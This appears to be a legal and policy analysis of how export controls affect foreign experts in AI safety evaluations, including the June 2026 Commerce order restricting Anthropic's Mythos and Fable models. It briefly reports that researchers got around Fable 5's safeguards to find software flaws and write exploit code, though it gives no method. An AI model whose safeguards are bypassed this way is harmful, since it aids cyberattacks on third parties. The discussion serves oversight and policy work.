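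The EAR rule can also make a person's position worse. If the British colleague had later become a permanent resident of South Africa, the release would count as an export to South Africa, even though she had only ever been a British citizen.

The ITAR rule is broader. According to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations, and Boston College's *Key Definitions*, it treats a release as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. A release to the South African who became British would therefore be an export to both South Africa and Britain, even if he had given up his South African citizenship years earlier.

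The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* says that DDTC also considers a person's country of birth. Birth in a country often brings citizenship, so it is a good reason to ask about past nationality, but the regulation itself refers to citizenship and residency. Someone born in China to British parents should not count as Chinese on that ground alone if she never acquired Chinese citizenship. If a British citizen once held Chinese citizenship, the evaluator could show her much EAR-controlled biological technology without a licence. However, the evaluator would have little prospect of getting permission to show her ITAR-controlled information, because the State Department's general policy is to deny ITAR licences for China.

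### US persons and weapons work

The EAR also restrict what "US persons" do to support weapons of mass destruction, and these restrictions can apply even when no controlled item changes hands. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they cover support for the development, production and use of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, including services that may assist or benefit such work in any way. The exclusions for published information and fundamental research do not lift these restrictions, because the rule controls the person's activity rather than the information.

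"US person" is unusually broad here and includes anyone in the United States, as well as US citizens, permanent residents and American companies wherever they are. The South African colleague in San Francisco is therefore a US person when he helps with weapons work, even though he is a foreign person when someone shows him controlled technology.

Bloomfield and colleagues think that asking a model for steps toward a weapon in a good-faith evaluation should not count as supporting the weapon's development, because testing a model is fundamentally different from developing a weapon. They still want BIS to confirm this, since researchers may otherwise fear prison. Their reading is sound for a test that produces only text, because nobody is developing a weapon that the tester could assist. It would give little protection to someone who kept helping a colleague after learning that the colleague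 was in contact with a weapons programme.

Another set of EAR controls applies to exports of unlisted items when the exporter knows that someone will use them for such weapons. CSET explains that awareness of a high probability of such use counts as knowledge and that, as in criminal law, deliberate ignorance is no defence. A developer therefore has reason to check a foreign evaluator's other clients and funding even if the answers will contain no listed technology, and this check should be enough if the evaluator is honest.

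The ITAR also regulate "defense services", which include helping a foreign person develop, produce or use an item on the Munitions List. An American who coached a foreign colleague through a military production method could provide such a service without handing over a document. In an ordinary evaluation, the colleague is only grading answers, so disclosing technical data during the coaching would be a stronger ground for objection than providing a defense service.

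### Nuclear technology and Part 810

Testing a model on nuclear topics can involve a third licensing agency, the Department of Energy. Its Part 810 rules cover unclassified technology and assistance for foreign nuclear activities, including the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium). BIS treats technology that the department exclusively controls as outside the EAR. An answer about how to build or operate an enrichment plant might therefore need the department's permission, but one about bomb design could fall under the Restricted Data offences or the ITAR.

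Part 810 also applies to some transfers to foreign nationals inside the United States. It exempts public information and fundamental research, and it generally authorizes many civilian nuclear transfers to listed countries. But sensitive activities such as enrichment and reprocessing need specific authorization for every country, so showing the British colleague an unpublished answer on enrichment would require it despite his nationality. Before granting a specific authorization, the Secretary of Energy must obtain the State Department's agreement and consult other agencies, and the process has historically taken many months.

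### Penalties

Civil liability is strict under both the EAR and the ITAR. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld this reading of the EAR in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). An evaluator's good intentions and careful records may persuade BIS to reduce or drop a penalty, but they do not rule out a violation.

| Rules | Maximum civil penalty per violation | Maximum criminal penalty for a wilful violation |
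|---|---|---|
| EAR | $374,474, or twice the transaction's value if greater | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |
| ITAR | About $1.27 million, or twice the transaction's value if greater | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |
| Part 810 | Over $100,000 | Usually 10 years in prison; life if the person intended to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation |

The EAR civil figure comes from the Compute Law Blog, and the ITAR figure was set in January 2025. These limits apply to each violation, so if BIS treated ten answers to the South African colleague as ten unlicensed exports, the EAR maximum would be about $3.7 million. A large developer might worry more about losing its export privileges, which both BIS and the State Department can take away.

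Actual penalties for researchers can be much lower. In 2021 Princeton University agreed to pay $54,000 to settle BIS charges that it had sent animal pathogens to foreign research institutions without licences on 37 occasions, which it had reported itself. Those were physical samples, and an agency might treat detailed weapons information differently, but the case shows that ordinary scientific work can lead to export penalties.

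A criminal conviction requires wilfulness, as the case of John Reece Roth shows. Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, gave Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to ITAR technical data from an Air Force drone project. A university export officer had warned him about the restrictions. He was sentenced to four years in prison, and an appeals court upheld his conviction in 2011. The court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data was on the Munitions List. An evaluator that ignores a warning from its lawyer is at much greater risk of conviction than one that misclassifies an answer.

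Rozenshtein describes the government's June 2026 order to Anthropic over Mythos and Fable as the first enforcement of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The order did not penalise anyone for a past test and, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes, did not refer to individual outputs. It therefore gives little indication of how BIS would treat an answer shown to a foreign evaluator.

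### Waiting for a licence

Getting a first licence from BIS or DDTC can take a month or more, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. A 1995 executive order generally gives agencies 90 days to decide a BIS application or refer the dispute to the President, though the clock can stop while the applicant supplies more information. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* reports that BIS's average processing speed fell during the first year and a half of the second Trump administration, partly because of staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

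An evaluator with a week of access has to apply for an export licence before testing starts, when it knows who its foreign testers are but not what answers the model will produce. It can describe the subjects of the planned questions, but if the description is too narrow, the licence may not cover the unexpected answer that most needs an expert's opinion. The evaluator then has to keep that answer from the foreign expert until an agency decides, and by then the developer may have released the model.

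## Is giving a foreign tester access to the model itself an export?

An export licence for a model's answers does not settle whether a foreign tester may use the model. A developer that sends a copy of the weights to London has exported them, though it may not need a licence. If the weights stay on an American server and the tester sends questions from London, the traditional view is that a controlled answer could be an export but the access itself is not. The Commerce Department took a different view in June 2026, when it restricted two Anthropic models. It lifted the restrictions within three weeks, and developers still do not know whether it would apply the same reasoning to a safety test.

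### Sending a copy of the weights

Rozenshtein thinks weights fit export law more easily than any other part of an AI system, because they are an item that someone can copy and run elsewhere. Export law can cover them even though they are only data. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, points out that BIS has controlled encryption software for decades.

Whether the exporter needs a licence depends on the Commerce Control List. For 22 months, the list had an entry for model weights, numbered 4E091, which BIS created in January 2025 as part of the AI diffusion rule. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, roughly double the figure for the most advanced models of the time. Exporting such weights anywhere in the world required a licence,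 which BIS would normally refuse unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 partner countries, including the UK. Exports to those recipients needed no licence if the recipient stored the weights in a facility that met BIS's security standards.

The entry classified models by training computation, so it treated a helpful-only version like the ordinary model. UK AISI could probably have received either version without a licence if its facilities were secure enough. The rule also exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of organisations based in the United States or the partner countries. An American evaluator could have relied on this exemption for a Brazilian biologist on its staff, but not for one it hired for a week of testing.

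BIS never enforced the entry. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, it announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule but left the text in the regulations. National Law Review warned in July 2026 that BIS could revive the control on weights without a new rule or public notice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had already concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress.

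BIS removed the entry, 4E091, on 19 November 2026, when it published a new interim final rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the removal also covered a related provision on weights that companies had trained abroad using controlled chips.

Items without their own entry usually fall into a residual category called EAR99, which exporters can send to most countries without a licence. So a developer can probably send an unmitigated model to a British evaluator without a licence, unless another entry applies or the developer has reason to suspect a prohibited user or use. BIS can still require a licence by letter. But developers are reluctant to send weights to anyone because they fear theft, so most foreign testing depends on remote access.

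### Letting a foreign tester send queries

BIS first dealt with remote access in a January 2009 advisory opinion, a written answer to a question about how the rules apply. It concluded that a company renting out computing power over the internet was not exporting, because it sent the customer no goods, software or technology. In 2011 BIS concluded that cloud companies were not making deemed exports to their foreign network administrators, who might see customers' controlled data. It reaffirmed the 2009 position in 2014.

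According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a company that hosts a program on an American server and lets foreigners use it has not exported it, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology.

A remote test of an unmitigated model fits this description, since the tester sends prompts and receives text while the weights stay on the developer's server. The same reasoning should cover fine-tuning if the altered model also stays there. But the condition about controlled technology still applies, so an answer that contains such technology can be an export even if access to the model is not.

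BIS wrote these opinions long before anyone used a large language model. An online accounting program returns a user's own figures in a new form, but a model may give a user a technical method he did not have. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as access to a capability rather than possession of a technology. That difference may hardly matter to a policymaker worried about cyberattacks.

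Access is also easier to control than a program that anyone can copy. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) compares the Anthropic episode with the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed once encryption programs were freely available around the world. But the developer of a closed model can switch off the service. This makes controls on access practical, but does not show that BIS already has the power to impose them.

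### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains that Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong safeguards for public release, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Days after Fable 5's release in June 2026, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around its safeguards that let them use it to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reported the finding to the government.

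On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. BIS can use such a letter to tell a single company that it needs a licence for stated exports, without publishing a rule. Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. HSF Kramer (2026) says that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, which led to the worldwide shutdown.

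The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Malay Mail's *US bans foreign access to Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, later said officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. He said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said it had exposed a handful of minor flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could find.

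On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also added classifiers that block most uses of Amazon's technique, though they stop some harmless requests too. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

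### Evaluators and UK AISI

UK AISI is a foreign organisation, so the letter of 12 June applied to it. Nothing public suggests that it or any other evaluator had an exemption. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered cyber defenders from international partners, whose work is similar to UK AISI's. Anthropic could perhaps have kept a separate connection open for testers, but on the Commerce Department's reading it would have needed a licence to let UK AISI use it.

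The letter itself did not stop Anthropic from serving American evaluators as long as no foreign employee used the models, but the worldwide shutdown removed this advantage. From 26 June, an American evaluator on the approved list could have let all its staff, including foreign staff, use Mythos 5, but no public account of the list mentions an evaluator.

UK AISI regained access to Mythos 5 within weeks and used it in the July cybersecurity exercise that went wrong. Anthropic was supposed to be limiting Mythos 5 to approved American organisations at the time, so either the US government had agreed to an exception or the limit did not cover government testing. Neither Anthropic nor either government has explained which.

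Anthropic then released the next version, Mythos 5.1, to vetted American organisations on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that similar American organisations got access. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays the same report, says some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to leave the institute out, but nobody has confirmed this. Anthropic declined to comment on the decision. It had said the week before that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

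OpenAI gave UK AISI its Astra model before release in September. But by 25 September, there were reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

No published export control required these refusals. A developer may have refused because of an informal request, to avoid another confrontation with the Commerce Department, or for its own commercial reasons. A general export authorization would help only with the legal part of the problem, because the developer could still refuse.

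### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. One is section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

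It is unclear whether a model is a "technology" under section 4817. As in the EAR, the term means information needed for some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not identify that item. The EAR's definition mentions "models", but that word has been there since at least 1996 and presumably refers to physical or engineering models. The 2025 entry had covered weights, so treating the model itself as controlled technology would be new. Section 4817 also requires agencies to identify emerging technologies through a process that includes public notice and comment, but the June letters never appeared in the Federal Register.

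The government could reply that a model capable of writing attack code supplies information for developing cyber weapons. That is a reasonable argument for controlling the attack code, but not for restricting a foreign employee who asks the model to summarise a meeting.

Section 744.22 has a firmer factual basis, because Chinese or Russian intelligence services could plainly use a model that finds unknown software flaws. The objection is to the order's scope: the section covers particular users and countries, but Lutnick's order restricted every foreign person everywhere, a step Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The Atlantic Council also criticises BIS for suspending whole models without tying its action to a specific prohibited use.

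The government could argue that a worldwide restriction was the only effective one, since Anthropic could not tell a Canadian developer from a Chinese agent posing as one. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign access would need a justification of this kind, based on the weakness of Anthropic's safeguards. This argument is plausible for a public chatbot with anonymous users, but much less so for a named evaluator whose staff the developer has vetted.

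Both grounds also face the objection that remote access is not an export. The three advisory opinions were still on BIS's website when Mayer Brown wrote in June, and companies across the industry had relied on them. BIS can change its interpretation, but it would have to explain why using a model remotely transfers an item when using other software remotely does not.

### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, which makes legal software, sued the government on 23 June. According to SC Magazine UK, members of its development team in Canada had lost access to the models. Legion wants the court to strike down the directive and forbid its enforcement, arguing in part that the department exceeded its statutory powers.

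That ground matters because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies. Legion therefore has to persuade a court that Lutnick acted outside the law, not just that he explained himself poorly. Its strongest arguments are the objections about remote access and worldwide scope.

Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide. Legion can reply that the department could send the same letter again and withdraw it before a court could rule, and American courts sometimes make an exception for such cases. Commentators have reported no ruling. Even if Legion wins, the court might decide only that this letter was too broad, which would leave BIS free to write a narrower one about unmitigated models.

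### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would amend the 2018 act to let BIS regulate remote access to items under the EAR. BIS appeared to assume that power in June. Critics of the June letter see the bill as evidence that BIS does not already have this power. The inference is fair but not conclusive, because legislatures sometimes pass laws to remove doubt.

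The Remote Access Security Act had not become law by mid-November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other export bills to the annual defence act: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The Remote Access Security Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

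If it did pass, foreign testing would not automatically require a licence, because BIS would still have to decide which items and users to control. But a developer could no longer rely on the argument that remote access is outside export law.

### The November rule on chips

BIS has begun to regulate one kind of remote access without the new statute. The interim final rule that ended the diffusion rule also restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from avoiding existing chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries.

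The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. That is about 760 high-end chips, using Perkins Coie's conversion for the diffusion rule. An evaluator sending prompts will use far less than that, and a British evaluator with no Chinese owner is not a restricted customer anyway. The rule therefore does not make an ordinary foreign test an export.

The rule does show how BIS may treat its older opinions. WilmerHale describes it as a significant exception to the guidance on cloud computing. BIS also claims that a 2023 chip restriction already covered some remote use of this kind, and it invites companies that violated that restriction to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) objects that this makes the prohibition retroactive. A developer that relies on the 2009 opinion to give foreign testers access might worry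 that BIS will one day make a similar claim about models.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable, and a court might reject them. A developer would still be safer relying on a written BIS opinion about its own testing than on a letter BIS wrote to another company about computing power.

### What developers can infer about unmitigated models

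Amazon's researchers used a trick to bypass the safeguards and got something close to what an evaluator receives when a developer removes them. If the department thought the mere possibility of such a bypass justified a worldwide licence requirement, a developer cannot assume that the department would ignore a decision to give a foreign tester a model without safeguards.

The order in which the models returned suggests the opposite. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but Lutnick let named partners use it while Fable 5 was still unavailable to everyone. He seems to have cared more about who could use the model than about whether it would refuse requests. A closed test with a short list of vetted people looks much more like the arrangement he approved than the public release he stopped. He also let the approved organisations' foreign employees use Mythos 5, which is encouraging for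 an American evaluator with international staff, but less so for an evaluator based abroad, since the organisations Anthropic described were all American.

| Access | Usual position in December 2026 | Under the letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| A developer sends weights to an evaluator in London | Export, probably without a licence requirement | Licence required |
| A tester in London queries a model in the United States | Not an export, though a controlled answer can be | Licence required |
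| A foreign employee of an American evaluator queries it from San Francisco | Not a deemed export, though a controlled answer can be | Licence required |
| A US citizen or permanent resident queries it from San Francisco | Not an export | No licence required, but Anthropic disabled the model |

The June letter never applied to companies other than Anthropic, and Anthropic's licence requirement has ended. A developer that has received no letter can still reasonably treat remote access by a foreign evaluator as lawful without a licence. It should be less confident if officials have specifically warned it, or if the test concerns the kind of cyber capability that prompted the letter.

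A developer should also be able to cut off foreign testers without cutting off everyone else. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. Collecting this information from a dozen evaluators is far easier than collecting it from millions of customers, so an order like the one in June need not end a whole testing programme. It would still end foreign testers' access within hours, perhaps in the middle of a one-week test.

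Officials can also influence access without using export law. National Law Review cites reports that OpenAI gave the government approval rights over certain customers in June, when it released GPT-5.6 to a small group first. That same month, the White House had created a voluntary framework for reviewing models before their release. A lawyer who finds no licence requirement may therefore still advise a developer to tell the government before giving a foreign institute an unmitigated model.

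The episode could also make developers more reluctant to allow good testing. The department acted after outside researchers found a weakness and their company's chief executive told the government. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if it can lead to enforcement. Companies may also stop sharing information with other evaluators who report to a government. A developer may not want to commission a test that could lead to its product being taken off the market, particularly if a competitor has commissioned none.

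### Results sent from Britain or the EU

When a British evaluator sends its results to an American developer, the information leaves the UK, so British export law applies as well. That law covers emails and other electronic transfers as well as physical goods, under the Export Control Order 2008 and the dual-use regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU. EU countries apply Regulation 2021/821. The British and EU control lists give many items, including pathogens and the related technology, the same numbers as the American list.

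The evaluator can send a table of scores freely, but a transcript containing a workable method for producing a listed pathogen may need a licence, even though the method came from the developer's own server. A prompt may need one too. If an expert in London includes unpublished production details in a question to a server in California, she has sent that information abroad before the model answers.

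Both systems exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research. The research exemption covers work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles. A contract to test a commercial model has a practical purpose, so an evaluator would struggle to rely on this exemption even if it were free to publish everything.

General authorisations are more useful, because under them exporters in Britain and the EU can send many dual-use items to the United States and other close partners without an individual licence, although they may have to register and keep records. Some sensitive items are excluded, so the evaluator has to check the entry that covers the information. These authorisations also do not cover military technology. If an answer describes a pathogen adapted for use in war, the evaluator may need a separate military licence to send that answer even to the model's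 developer.

The EU regulation has separate rules for technical assistance, which it defines broadly enough to include advice, training and testing services. So an evaluator in Paris is probably providing technical assistance if it explains to an overseas developer why a biological safeguard failed. But the provider needs authorisation only if the assistance relates to listed items and the authorities have told it that those items may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. A provider that already knows of such a use must notify the authorities. Assistance to the United States, the UK and several other partners is exempt, so the Paris evaluator could advise an American developer without authorisation under this rule.

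British law similarly restricts technical assistance to people abroad when the provider knows, suspects or has been told by the government that the assistance may serve a weapons programme. Helping a developer stop its model from assisting such programmes is a different activity. But the evaluator would need to stop and seek advice if it had reason to think that someone at the client wanted the weapons information for some purpose other than making the model safer.

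Neither Britain nor the EU has a general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule. A tester in London can normally show a controlled answer to a South African colleague in the same room without a British export licence, although Britain does restrict transfers inside the country if the information may be for a weapons programme abroad. The EU's rules on technical assistance can apply to help given to a non-EU resident visiting the EU, but they depend on residence rather than citizenship.

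American law may still apply to the information. If the answer counts as a US-origin item, emailing it to a virologist in Paris could be a re-export under the EAR as well as an export under British law. A British licence or general authorisation would not satisfy BIS, so the evaluator would have to check both sets of rules before sending the email.

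## How could export rules make room for safety testing?

American developers and evaluators can already share some controlled information with foreign testers without applying for a licence each time. These permissions suit people from allied countries with a permanent job at one organisation, but work much less well for specialists who join a test at short notice. They are almost no help for sharing information about military biological agents.

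### Permissions that already exist

The broadest permission lets citizens of Australia Group countries receive certain biological technology under the EAR without a licence. Bloomfield and colleagues think this may be enough for developers whose foreign staff come mainly from those countries. But the permission depends only on the recipient's country, so it covers a British biologist whom nobody has vetted and excludes a South African with a long record of trusted work on biodefence.

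As Bloomfield and colleagues describe it, License Exception GOV lets an exporter send controlled technology to a foreign ministry, agency or international organisation that is working with the United States or an ally on counterproliferation or biodefence. The recipient must use the technology for official, non-commercial purposes, so a private evaluator abroad cannot rely on the exception. UK AISI perhaps could, though it already benefits from Britain's membership of the Australia Group. The exception would matter more to a government institute in a country outside the group. Even then, a lawyer might ask whether the test serves the government or the developer, because a developer that wants a model checked before launch has a commercial motive. The institute has a stronger case for using the exception if its own government wants the results.

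BIS and DDTC can both issue authorizations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named foreign recipients. An evaluator with foreign biologists on its permanent staff could apply long before any developer offers it a model, so the month or more that the first application takes would cause little delay to testing. Applying early doesn't help when the evaluator has to call in a foreign virologist partway through a test to interpret an answer that nobody else can. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that each deemed-export application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials check for the risk that the person will pass the technology on.

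DDTC's authorizations also cover only specified technical data. An applicant can describe the data broadly to allow for unexpected answers, but a broad description gives officials more reason to hesitate.

Organisations without a licence can use a technology control plan to keep controlled information away from people who are not allowed to receive it. BIS expects such a plan to cover management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. Most industries log who opened which stored file. Just Security argues that AI companies should log prompts and answers instead, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

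A control plan does not authorize any export, so it works for an organisation with enough US citizens and permanent residents to handle the restricted material while everyone else does other work. A large developer can divide its staff this way, but a team of six whose only toxin expert is Brazilian can't, because the plan would keep her from reading the answers the team most needs her to judge.

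### Why the exemptions for close allies do not help

The ITAR's exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia exclude biological agents, so they can help only with other kinds of test. An evaluator testing what a model knows about radar might be able to use an exemption to share the answers with a British colleague, if it met the other conditions. In a biological test, sharing an answer with the same colleague requires DDTC's authorization if the answer covers a pathogen modified for military use rather than a natural one.

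Another ITAR provision, section 126.18, can allow a foreign organisation that DDTC has authorized to receive technical data to share it with regular employees from other countries. The organisation must rely on security clearances from its own government or screen the employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with their agents. UK AISI could use this provision for a French employee, but only if it already had an authorization.

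### Guidance, an exception and an exemption

Bloomfield and colleagues propose that BIS and DDTC begin by issuing written guidance. In it, the agencies would confirm that good-faith biosecurity tests serve national security, explain which licences suit them, and commit to deciding test-related applications within a fixed time. They would also confirm that such tests need no licence under the EAR's separate restrictions on US persons who support weapons work.

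That last confirmation would be the easiest to give, because it involves no transfer to a foreigner. A promise of fast decisions is harder to keep, because BIS has recently become slower and a one-week test would need a decision within days.

An agency can issue guidance quickly, but it can also reinterpret it later, as BIS did in November with its old opinions on cloud computing. The paper therefore also proposes a licence exception in the EAR and a parallel exemption in the ITAR. These would let approved organisations test models and work on safeguards with foreign specialists without a licence for each case. Covering safeguard work is important because an engineer who repairs a filter may need to read the protocol that got past it.

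They suggest four conditions:

- The foreign specialists come from listed low-risk countries.
- The organisation has biosecurity procedures and screens its personnel.
- It keeps records of the evaluations for the government to review.
- It undergoes periodic audits.

The agencies would approve organisations rather than individual transfers, so an evaluator could add a qualified specialist during a test. The table compares how the proposal and the current rules would treat a model's answer about a dangerous pathogen.

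| Recipient | If the EAR apply today | If the ITAR apply today | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| British biologist at an American evaluator | Often no licence | DDTC authorization | No licence if the evaluator has approval |
| South African colleague | Probably a BIS licence | DDTC authorization | No licence only if South Africa is on the low-risk list |
| Chinese colleague | BIS licence | Refusal likely | Probably no change |
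| UK AISI | Often no licence | DDTC authorization | No licence if the agencies accept it as a recipient |

If the low-risk list resembled the Australia Group's membership, the EAR exception would change little for biological tests, because citizens of those countries can often receive the technology already. Most of the benefit would come from the ITAR exemption, which would be harder to obtain because the State Department has kept its exemptions for close allies narrow.

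The proposal calls for BIS and DDTC to deal with chemical, radiological and nuclear tests at the same time, but neither agency can waive the Energy Department's Part 810 rules on nuclear assistance. The proposal also doesn't cover cybersecurity, which led the Commerce Department to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### OpenAI's broader request

The general authorization that Lehane requested for OpenAI would go further, since it was not limited to CBRN work and could include cybersecurity. He proposed no list of countries, record-keeping duty or audit. A South African virologist who passed OpenAI's vetting could therefore take part, whereas Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal might exclude her because of her citizenship.

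The letter may have left out conditions only because it was short, and BIS and DDTC would presumably add their own before granting anything. But without conditions, the company would decide who counts as vetted and what counts as a safety test, and the government might learn of a mistake only if the company reported it. The narrower proposal is more likely to be accepted because officials could check how organisations use it.

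Lehane alternatively asked for confirmation that companies need no authorization. This would be simpler, but BIS would have difficulty truthfully confirming it for an unpublished method of producing a listed pathogen, because of how the EAR defines technology. BIS could more easily confirm that the controls do not cover scores, general explanations or published methods, which would at least reduce the number of answers lawyers have to examine.

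### A published rule instead of company letters

An exception for controlled answers would not protect a test if the Commerce Department sent another letter like the one Anthropic received in June, which restricted the models themselves. The department never published that letter as a rule, so it gave other developers no standard to compare their own models with.

The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, suggests a published control in the 0Y521 series of the Commerce Control List. BIS uses this series as a temporary category for items it wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. In January 2020, it added software that automates the analysis of satellite and aerial images. Under such a control, BIS would identify the technical features that concern it, so every developer could see whether its model had them.

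The abandoned export control entry for model weights, 4E091, covered models based on how much computation was used to train them. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that this total included later fine-tuning, and that the entry excluded closed models less powerful than the best open ones. The control would therefore have loosened automatically as open models improved.

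Computing operations are easy to count but are a poor measure of whether a model can help make a weapon. A threshold based on capability would track the danger more closely, but a developer can't know whether its model exceeds such a threshold until someone has tested it without safeguards. If the rule required a licence for a foreign specialist to take part in that test, the developer would need to know the result before it could lawfully invite her. A capability threshold would therefore need an exception for testing. Otherwise evaluators might be worse off than they are now, when most foreign access needs no licence.

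China has also proposed published thresholds. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, a draft would restrict exports of core technology for models trained on "important data" if the models have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. Some exports would qualify for automatic licensing, which could suit safety tests because the government would have a record of who received access and the evaluator would not have to wait.

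A clear rule would reduce the government's freedom to act quickly, which some officials value. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, vowed in October 2026 to use tools including export controls against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government. If BIS wrote a testing exception, it would have to state whether the exception still applied to a company that received a letter.

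### If vetting fails

A vetted tester might still copy a weapons protocol and pass it to a hostile government. An audit might reveal this months later but could not get the protocol back. Individual licensing has an advantage here because officials can check an applicant against intelligence that no private evaluator has.

However, the rules already allow much of this risk. A US citizen can read the same protocol without a licence and could also leak it. The same is true of a British citizen if the EAR apply and the Australia Group permission covers the answer. Requiring approved organisations to keep records and carry out screening would make some of these transfers safer.

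Screening could also be stricter for people with more dangerous access. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes basic checks of immigration status and government watch lists for most employees, and a review of foreign contacts for those who run CBRN or cyber tests. The few people who could move a model's weights or disable its safeguards would face the most rigorous checks. An evaluator who receives a model without safeguards can get the same dangerous answers as someone who disables them, so there is a good case for checking her just as carefully.

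Private employers may struggle to carry out such checks. In California, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written consent and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates should not see their counterintelligence assessments. Government help might solve this problem. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with AI companies on security, and lists personnel vetting as one form of assistance. The agencies could keep the sensitive information and give the employer only a recommendation.

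Nationality limits could also exclude many AI researchers from safety testing. Just Security cites a count in which 38% of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China. Because the count covers AI researchers, not biologists, it is more relevant to developers' own safety teams than to outside virologists. The ITAR have a policy of denying export licenses for China, so Just Security says companies may have to keep Chinese nationals out of some CBRN tests, but argues that companies should still let them use the models for other work.

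### If companies abuse an exception

A company could call ordinary product development "safety testing", or give a foreign customer early access and describe the customer as an evaluator. The agencies could make this harder by requiring a written test plan that names the participants and the capability they will measure. They could then check the testing records against the plan and withdraw approval from an organisation that abused the exception.

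Strict conditions also create a risk for honest users. Civil liability does not depend on fault, so an evaluator that relied on the exception but lost some of its records might have to pay a penalty for an unlicensed export. A small organisation might exclude foreign testers rather than take that risk. The agencies could address this by separating the essential conditions, such as who may receive an answer, from administrative duties whose breach would lead only to a warning or a deadline for correction.

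### The incentive to test well

Bloomfield and colleagues recognise that export controls can also encourage testing. If a released model gives controlled biological information to a foreign user, its developer may be responsible for the export, so the developer has a reason to find out before release what the model will reveal. A carelessly written exemption could weaken that reason.

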